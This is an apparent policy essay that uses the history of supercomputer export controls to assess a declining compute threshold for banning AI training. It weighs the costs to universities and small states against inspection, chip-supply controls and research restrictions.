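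The industry also argued that foreign rivals would take any sales American companies lost and spend the profits on research, until they overtook the United States. It said this would hurt the armed forces too, because they increasingly relied on commercial technology. But the sales at stake were small. In 2001 the Commerce Department received 16 licence applications for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS and approved 15. In 2004, China bought about 3 per cent of American exports of computers and components, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson.

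Clusters were a better argument for raising the limit. As the State Department told GAO in its reply, a lower limit would have protected very little if clusters could reach 85,000 MTOPS by the end of 2001 and do most of what a single machine could. But GAO was right that the administration had studied only one of the bounds. Without a list of the uses that clusters could not handle, the administration could not judge whether a limit of 190,000 MTOPS gave buyers any important new capability.

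### A new measure in 2006

By then, officials and companies agreed that MTOPS was a poor measure. It overrated computers built from ordinary processors compared with traditional supercomputers, and was becoming hard to calculate. In 2005 the United States and Japan proposed a new measure to the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the group of exporting countries that had succeeded CoCom. All the members accepted it, and the United States adopted it on 24 April 2006.

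The new measure, adjusted peak performance, counts trillions of 64-bit operations per second. It multiplies peak speed by 0.9 for vector processors, the type used in traditional supercomputers, and by 0.3 for all others. It also does not add together the machines in most clusters. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006), a cluster joined by an ordinary network such as Ethernet counts only as its fastest single unit. In the guide's examples, a Cray supercomputer with 4,096 processors scores 6.39, while a cluster of four-processor servers with similar processors scores 0.00624, however many servers it contains.

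This confined the controls to machines that governments had some chance of tracking, but buyers could still build the clusters that had undermined the old limit. The same solution wouldn't work for AI. Developers train large models on thousands of linked chips, so a treaty that exempted clusters would cover almost none of what it was meant to control.

### Applying the test to AI

The upper bound on a compute limit meant to ban dangerous AI training is the least compute that could train the dangerous system, and the lower bound is the largest run a developer could hide. Algorithmic progress divides the upper bound by g each year, while cheaper chips raise the lower bound. Suppose the dangerous system needs 10^27 FLOP today and a hidden project can manage 10^24 with about 100 H100s, a gap of a factor of 1,000. If g is 3 and hidden projects keep the same budget while chips improve at their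 recent rate, the gap shrinks about 4.5-fold a year, as fast as the cost of a fixed capability falls. It closes after log(1000)/log(4.5), or about 4.6 years, when both bounds are at 6.3 x 10^24 FLOP. It would take 6.3 years to close if only algorithms improved, and 2.6 years if g were 10 and chips also improved.

Lowering the threshold on a schedule works only until the compute needed to train a dangerous system falls below the smallest run inspectors can find. Governments could then give up on preventing that capability and use a higher threshold to prevent a more demanding one, as the United States did with supercomputers. A country that wants a bomb or a fighter aircraft needs materials and factories as well as a computer, so other controls remain when limits on computer exports fail. But a trained AI model may need little more than chips to run on, so giving up on preventing an AI capability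 is acceptable only if society can withstand its spread.

Export controls applied to the sale of a computer and gave governments little power over its later use. American officials could sometimes visit an exported machine to confirm where it was, but they could not tell what its owner was doing with it. China allowed no such visits until 1998, and by early 2002 about 700 checks there were outstanding. A buyer with a slower computer could also do many of the same calculations by waiting longer. Waiting would not get a developer around a limit on training compute. To enforce that limit, however, inspectors would have to know what the chips are doing, which export officials were never able to find out.

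Chip supply favours AI controls, because a few factories make today's advanced AI chips, whereas in the 1990s dozens of companies sold computers through dealers all over the world. If governments can track new chips from the factory, the lower bound should rise more slowly than it did for supercomputers. Older chips could still raise it. One supercomputer maker told Goodman and colleagues that customers removed half of its systems within four years of installing them. If data centres replace AI chips as quickly, a treaty would also have to control where the old ones go.

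Lowering a limit on AI training compute would be politically harder than raising the export limit was. Computer companies wanted the export limit to rise, so they supplied officials with evidence and pressed for reviews. AI developers would have reason to resist reductions, since any delay would let them train more capable models. Governments might delay for the same reason. In 2002 the United States raised its licensing limit to 190,000 MTOPS while the Wassenaar limit was still 28,000, which gave American exporters an advantage and drew complaints from other members. Under a declining schedule, a government could gain a similar advantage by keeping its threshold unchanged while others lowered theirs.

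## When the threshold reaches universities, firms and small states

A ban on training above 10^24 FLOP, the level in MIRI's draft treaty, would already rule out some public research. In 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open language model with 70 billion parameters. *Apertus* (2025) reports that training it took 6.74 x 10^24 FLOP, nearly seven times the proposed limit. Each later cut in the threshold would prohibit smaller projects, eventually including ones that a single research group can pay for.

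### Who can train at each scale

An H100 running at 40 per cent of its full 16-bit speed performs about 4 x 10^14 operations per second. A cluster of 512 would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 57 days:

10^24 / (512 x 9.89 x 10^14 x 0.4) = 4.9 x 10^6 seconds

Scher and colleagues put the 2025 price of 16 chips at about $500,000. At that price, the cluster would cost about $16 million, which a rich university or a medium-sized firm can afford. In 2024, Princeton University announced a cluster of 300 H100s for language-model research. Princeton's cluster could do the same run in a little over three months.

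Renting makes such runs possible for many more people. In mid-October 2026, an H100 cost $2.74 an hour to rent according to an index of actual rentals, while the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). The table applies both prices to chips running at 40 per cent of full speed.

| Training run | H100-hours | Rental cost | Time on 512 H100s |
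|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 7,000 | $19,000 to $25,000 | 14 hours |
| 10^24 FLOP | 700,000 | $1.9 to $2.5 million | 57 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | 7 million | $19 to $25 million | 19 months |

Training in an 8-bit format might cost about half as much. The table's costs cover only chip time, but they are consistent with Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026), which tracks models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and puts their training cost at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more.

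A home computer is still far too slow for most of this training. A consumer graphics card that sustains 10^14 operations per second would take about three years to perform 10^22 FLOP and about 300 years to perform 10^24.

Public research computers can do much larger runs, and their projects have grown quickly. In 2022 an international group of researchers trained the language model BLOOM on 384 A100 chips of a French government-funded machine. *BLOOM* (2022) reports that this took about three and a half months and 1.08 million chip-hours, or roughly 5 x 10^23 FLOP if the chips ran at 40 per cent of full speed. Apertus, trained on the Swiss computer Alps, used more than ten times as much compute. Its developers estimate that they could repeat the run in about 90 days on 4,096 chips. At that pace, the same chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in four and a half months. *An Engineering Journey Training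 Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes the project as the first of its kind for academia at that model size.

The Swiss team has since trained the model further. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports about 1.5 million chip-hours of additional training for the 70-billion-parameter version, or roughly 1.7 x 10^24 FLOP if the chips ran as fast as in the original run. MIRI's draft would limit further training of older models to 10^23 FLOP, so it would prohibit this update as well as a new model of that size.

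Most AI chips are in the United States and China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the United States hosted about 75 per cent of the AI supercomputer performance in its dataset in March 2025, and China about 15 per cent. Foreign companies own some of these machines, and customers elsewhere can rent time on many of them. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

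The remaining share is still enough for many training runs. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. One per cent of that would fill 334 clusters of 512 chips. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that European AI data centres will reach about 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026, enough for roughly 2 million H100s. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) describes private clusters at SoftBank, Fujitsu and NEC in Japan, and a national AI research centre in the Philippines.

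Many governments also want their own models, partly for reasons of language, culture and control over data. According to the Korean news report *세계 각국 소버린 AI, 엔비디아에 종속* (Park, 2026), the market research firm Counterpoint counted more than 170 such models in 55 countries outside the United States and China, and about 92 per cent of the models relied on Nvidia chips.

### Barnett's two stages

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett, who also co-wrote MIRI's draft, asks whether governments that later decide to restrain AI will still be able to. He lists 15 developments that could prevent them from doing so and classifies each as reversible, difficult to reverse or almost impossible to reverse. He puts continued algorithmic progress in the last class.

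Algorithmic progress weakens a compute limit in two stages. First, developers become able to train a dangerous model with less compute than the threshold allows, even in an inspected data centre, so governments have to lower the threshold. Later, the same model needs so little compute that someone can train it on a cluster too small for inspectors to monitor. Lowering the threshold does not help then, because nobody is checking whether training runs on such clusters exceed it.

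With the numbers in MIRI's draft, the second stage would follow soon after the first. On MIRI's assumptions, 16 H100s perform about 5 x 10^23 FLOP in a year, half the ban level. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year (g = 3), a capability that first becomes achievable with a legal 10^24 FLOP run will become achievable on an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s less than eight months later, if the developer will wait a year for the result.

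Consumer hardware would take longer. A card that sustains 10^14 operations per second performs about 3 x 10^21 FLOP in a year. A capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need only that much after about nine years if g is 3, or four and a half if g is 10.

Barnett considers the spread of chips merely difficult to reverse, and a state's refusal to accept inspections reversible. A government can buy back or confiscate chips, and a new leader can let inspectors in, but nobody can remove a training method from every paper, code library and researcher's memory. He also rates the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model "almost impossible" to reverse. The files of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, so people can copy them easily, and no one can prove that every copy is gone. The 16 H100s that MIRI's draft exempts have 1.28 terabytes of memory, enough to run a model of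 that size without training anything.

The rating is most convincing for published methods. Companies keep some of their best techniques secret, and a small group would have to learn much of the skill of training a large model through practice. If many improvements save the most compute in very large runs, as Gundlach and colleagues' work indicates, they will also help a 16-chip cluster less than the average rate implies. The second stage could therefore come later than these calculations suggest, though it would be no easier to reverse.

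Barnett says governments will have no clear sign that they are about to lose control, so he wants them to act early. His proposals include tracking chips and developing ways to monitor them, which governments could do without committing to a ban. But early tracking burdens chip owners for a danger that may never appear at their scale.

### What inspectors would need from a campus

Each reduction in the threshold gives inspectors more places to check. If 1 per cent of the world's AI chips were in clusters of 512, they would be spread across 334 sites, rising to more than 10,000 if the clusters had 16 chips each. By comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors a little over 700 declared nuclear facilities, with about 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals.

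Smaller sites are also harder to find. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services can easily locate clusters of 100,000 chips and can probably locate those of 10,000. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be difficult to find. Other proposals are less strict. Two of those that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would regulate clusters from 10^17 and 10^18 operations per second, or about 100 and 1,000 H100s. These thresholds would exempt many universities, but 100 H100s at 40 per cent of full speed can perform 10^24 FLOP in less than ten months.

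Ignoring small sites is risky because developers may learn to combine them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that several clusters of around 5,000 chips could carry out one large training run together, and that a state breaking an agreement would have good reason to try. It concludes that inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small data centres.

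MIRI's draft counts every supercomputer as a cluster that inspectors must monitor. A university with one would have to update its chip records every 90 days, give 14 days' notice before moving any of the chips, and get permission to throw away broken ones. Before approving a training run, inspectors could see its data, which might include patients' records or a company's trade secrets. The draft has rules against copying and disclosure, but a hospital that shared its records with a university might still refuse to let foreign officials look at them.

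The rule that monitored runs may use only approved techniques would probably hurt universities most. A company that wants a better customer-service system can often use last year's methods, but many academic computer scientists work on finding new ones. They couldn't use even a harmless new method in a monitored run until it was added to the approved list.

If the ban's threshold fell from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP, the ban would cover a training run that costs about $19,000. The threshold would fall that far in a little over four years at g = 3 and in two years at g = 10. If the monitoring threshold stayed a hundred times lower, it would be 10^20 FLOP, which a single consumer card reaches in 12 days. AlphaFold took about that much compute to train, so a biology laboratory would have to report a model of that size unless it had an exemption.

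Some of this checking could be less intrusive. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites software that recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, without reading the customer's code. That result comes from cloud systems whose users were not trying to hide anything, and nobody has systematically tested the method against people who disguise their work. The method might be good enough to decide which campuses to visit, but not to clear a suspect one.

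Scher and colleagues would also allow lighter checks at sensitive sites, such as military data centres, and admit that other owners may see this as unfair. A university could have foreign inspectors in its machine room while an intelligence agency's much larger computer was monitored remotely. The draft lets large data centres stay in private hands, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a shared site and use them over the internet, as cloud customers already do. That seems a modest burden for most firms, but a larger one for a laboratory that studies the hardware itself.

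### States that did not choose the limit

Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China may invite other states to debate a lower threshold, but those states get no vote unless the two governments admit them to the council. A country might join the agreement when the limit affects only one or two of its projects, and a few years later the limit might also cover most of its universities.

A state that stays out of the agreement would lose access to AI chips and chip-making equipment from members. Members could also stop it from renting chips or using AI models over the internet. Scher and colleagues describe access to chips as a benefit of joining, with sanctions as a stronger measure if needed, and expect that the two largest powers could bring in nearly every state. That may well be right as long as nearly all AI chips come from companies those powers can influence. But governments that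 joined under this pressure would do so reluctantly, and might not search their own universities very hard.

The founding states could not ignore everyone else. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up with it in around six months. If both countries stopped without enforcing the limit elsewhere, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. A lower threshold means more countries could be that next developer.

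Barnett points to the START treaties on nuclear weapons as evidence that hostile states can accept intrusive inspection. But the Soviet Union got to inspect American sites in return. A small state with one research computer would mainly be giving access, and would rely mostly on reports for assurance about what the United States and China were doing. Giving small states seats on the council, or at least a vote on reductions, would make the exchange fairer, but it would also let more governments delay a reduction.

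*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests the opposite approach, using export controls to keep most AI chips in a few countries so that fewer governments have to agree for inspections to work. This is simpler for inspectors, but other countries would have to rent computing power from the states that write the rules. Countries already funding national models to avoid such dependence are unlikely to accept it willingly.

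### Threats against a campus in a third country

A state can try to deter an AI project by threatening sabotage without the host government's consent, but such threats become harder to believe as the compute threshold that triggers them falls. A public campus is an especially poor target. At 10^24 FLOP, the target might be a national research computer that also runs climate simulations, in a country that has no quarrel with the state making the threat.

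Carrying out the threat would harm that other research, and perhaps a friendly government, to stop a run whose chips cost about $2 million to rent. The developer could also start again on another provider's chips, so it has little reason to believe the threat.

Barnett expects leaders who are worried enough to restrain their own companies to enforce the limit elsewhere too. This is plausible for a project they think could cause human extinction, but not for every small run that slightly exceeds a limit. For small runs, diplomatic pressure, export controls and help for local police are more plausible than sabotage, and they all depend on the other government's cooperation or on controlling its supply of chips.

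### Hooker's case against fixed thresholds

Hooker (2024) made the most thorough argument against using compute to set limits at all, before these very low limits were proposed. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, for any fixed threshold to work. Better data, further training after the initial run and more computation per question all make small models more capable. Hooker cites Aya 23 8B, which easily outperforms BLOOM despite having only 4.5 per cent as many parameters.

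Hooker also argues that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear at which scale. Governments chose 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP without explaining why those numbers were better than higher or lower ones. The rules also lacked enough detail on how to count operations, so developers could satisfy the wording without reducing the risk.

The comparison with BLOOM is weaker than it looks because it counts parameters instead of training compute. A small model trained on a lot of text can use as much compute as a large one trained on less. The same limitation applies to a newer example in the *AI Index Report 2026*, in which OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. But measurements based on training compute also show large efficiency gains, so Hooker's general point holds.

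*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) strengthens the objection. If a developer can make a model much more capable by running it for longer, a model below the threshold may become as powerful as one above it, and the risk then depends on how people use it. But extra running time stops helping at some point, and unless researchers first found ways to get past that point, a model at the level of GPT-4 might not make good use of 100,000 times the usual running compute.

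Lowering the limit on a schedule addresses Hooker's argument about change, but not the argument that too little is known to choose the limit well. A badly chosen limit remains badly chosen even if it is lowered at the right rate. Hooker would instead set the threshold at a percentile of the models released each year and combine compute with other measures in a risk index. This approach suits a rule about which models to examine, but a ban based on a percentile would keep tightening even if nothing had become more dangerous. If a treaty prohibited the largest tenth of each year's training runs, developers would train smaller models, which would lower the next year's cut-off.

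Defenders of thresholds reply that a crude first filter is better than testing everything. The AI newsletter Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that dangerous new capabilities will probably appear first in the largest models, so regulators should test those and restrict only the ones that prove risky. Without a threshold, startups would have to pay for expensive tests on models that almost certainly pose no danger. Heim and Koessler would similarly use both compute and capability thresholds.

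These replies defend the reporting rules that Hooker was criticising. They support a ban that applies to universities less well, and Transformer explicitly leaves open whether thresholds should rise or fall in the long run. A better defence of a ban is that a limit can be useful even if it eventually fails. Heim and Pilz think governments may sometimes be right to "buy time" by limiting irresponsible actors' access to compute. Scher and colleagues think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, though it might not be enough.

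The case for delay depends on how people use the time. Five years could be valuable if researchers made progress on alignment, or if governments prepared for weaker models to spread. The delay would be much less useful if companies stockpiled chips, because they could move straight to far larger training runs when the limit ended. A temporary limit also needs an end date or a test for lifting it. Otherwise officials may keep extending it to smaller projects after it has stopped preventing the dangerous ones.

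### Licences and exemptions

Governments could lower the general limit while exempting work they consider safe, as MIRI's draft allows. The technical body could also treat whole classes of training runs as approved by default. A university could then train a model to read X-rays without asking permission each time.

Exempting models by purpose works best when the finished model can do only one thing. A language model for doctors is harder to classify, because much of what makes it useful in a hospital also makes it useful elsewhere. Inspectors would have to examine the training data and test the model, so each exemption would depend on their judgement rather than on a simple count of computing power used. Large companies can employ people to argue for an exemption, but a small laboratory may abandon the project.

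Licences could also take account of the methods a developer uses. Heim and Koessler think highly of "effective compute", which adjusts the number of operations for the efficiency of the algorithms. Under this measure, a group using inefficient older methods could do a larger run than one using the latest methods. Students could still learn to train models, and scientists could repeat old experiments. But officials would have to verify the methods and would need an agreed efficiency factor for each one.

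### Smaller exempt clusters and limits on memory

Scher and colleagues expect that the technical body might have to cut the exempt cluster from 16 H100-equivalents to eight. Halving the size makes up for less than eight months of progress if g is 3, and less than four if g is 10. Each further cut leaves inspectors with smaller and more numerous clusters to find, so it takes more work to enforce than the last but gains only the same few months.

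A limit on memory might help for longer. Barnett suggests one as a defence against distributed training, in which a developer spreads a training run over many small clusters. Chips have to store the model and a good deal of related information during training, so a cluster with little memory cannot easily train a large model, however long it runs. Under MIRI's draft, a cluster's exemption already depends on its memory as well as its speed. A lower memory limit would also keep the largest existing models from running on exempt clusters.

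But researchers are trying to make models smaller and to train them with less memory as well as fewer operations, so a memory limit would need revision too. It would also affect people who need memory for other reasons, such as scientists running very large simulations, unless inspectors exempted them.

### Controlling the supply of chips

Controls are much easier to impose on chip factories than on campuses. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*. Scher and colleagues write that one company makes the most advanced lithography machines, and two or three dominate the supply of high-bandwidth memory. Their draft would track each new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and the council could limit how many chips factories make in a year. If tracking failed, governments could halt AI chip production altogether.

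Barnett recommends limiting direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and offering them remote access instead, so a university could keep doing its work without owning the chips. Limiting sales would do more than repeated searches to keep small clusters from multiplying. AI chips usually last only a few years, so the number already in private hands would gradually fall.

Recent experience with export controls suggests that smuggling could be a serious problem, though. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers moved about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million). The central estimate is about a third of all the AI computing power in China and would fill nearly 1,300 clusters of 512 chips. A treaty that included China would remove one large customer for smuggled chips, but lowering the legal limit would give other buyers more reason to pay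 for them.

Chips with built-in enforcement may arrive too late. Ansari says that on-chip counters of training operations still need research, and cites an estimate that such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. If g is 3, a threshold would have to fall by a factor of at least 400 in that time. Ansari notes that chip-making may also become less concentrated over a similar period.

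In practice, controls on the supply of chips can help to enforce a declining threshold only until home computers become powerful enough to reach it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* recommends confining compute rules to specialised AI chips, so that they affect ordinary consumers as little as possible. A threshold low enough to include gaming cards would go against that recommendation.

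### Restricting research instead of lowering the limit

A ban on research into more efficient training would slow the threshold's decline. If it reduced g from 3 to 1.5, the threshold would take more than 11 years to fall from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP, instead of a little over four. Most of the training that universities can legally do today would stay legal for much longer. For universities, the choice is partly between restricting what a few specialists may study and restricting the computers that everyone uses.

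Barnett thinks governments would need to restrict some research to restrain AI for more than a few months. He also says the restrictions could fail, because researchers could move to countries that don't cooperate, and a state that won't open its military data centres may not open its secret research programmes either.

The restrictions would cover teaching and publishing as well as experiments, so they could also affect universities that own no large cluster. Governments could start with restrictions on public funding and journals, which would affect fewer people than searches or criminal penalties and might still make several reductions in the threshold unnecessary.

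### Giving up the limit and preparing for misuse

Governments could stop trying to prevent small groups from reaching a particular capability and prepare for its misuse instead. The two-bound test from supercomputer controls leads to this choice when a limit can no longer keep up. Governments would have to build their defences during what Heim and Pilz call the critical period, after a leading company discovers the capability and before others catch up.

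The time this gives depends on the gap in compute. The table shows how many years a smaller developer would need to match a model trained with 5 x 10^26 FLOP, the size of the largest known runs in late 2025. The figures apply if the smaller developer's runs stay the same size and nobody releases or steals the larger model.

| Smaller developer's run | g = 3 | g = 10 | g = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 3.6 years | 1.7 years | 1.3 years |
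| 10^24 FLOP | 5.7 years | 2.7 years | 2.1 years |
| 10^22 FLOP | 9.8 years | 4.7 years | 3.6 years |

The faster rates are more relevant here because followers are copying a capability that already exists. A group that can afford 10^24 FLOP might therefore need two or three years to catch up. Larger companies would take less time, and anyone who obtained the leader's model would face no delay.

Two years could be enough to prepare for some kinds of cyberattack. A leading company could search widely used software for weaknesses and help its makers fix them. Hospitals, water companies and small businesses would then have to install the fixes, which can take much longer than finding the weaknesses. Scher and colleagues accept that defenders may eventually be able to secure critical systems, but expect a period in which attackers have capable AI and many systems are still exposed. Governments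 could shorten that period by paying for upgrades before the leaders find the dangerous capability.

The same two years may make little difference in biology, which Heim and Pilz warn may greatly favour attackers. Even if a better model helped design a vaccine, the vaccine would still have to be tested and manufactured.

The leader's earlier access helps least against loss of control, because the dangerous system would appear first in the leader's own laboratory, before the leader had anything to warn others about. For people who mainly fear a superintelligence that nobody can control, defence against misuse therefore cannot replace a limit on training.

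A government that tries a cap first and abandons it after several years may also have no stronger models with which to prepare, because the cap takes away the leaders' earlier access to them. It could avoid this by letting a few closely supervised laboratories train above the limit for defensive work. MIRI's draft already allows exemptions for safety evaluations, and the council might extend them to such work. Other states would then have to trust that the laboratories used their more capable models only for defence, while their own universities worked under a limit that kept falling.
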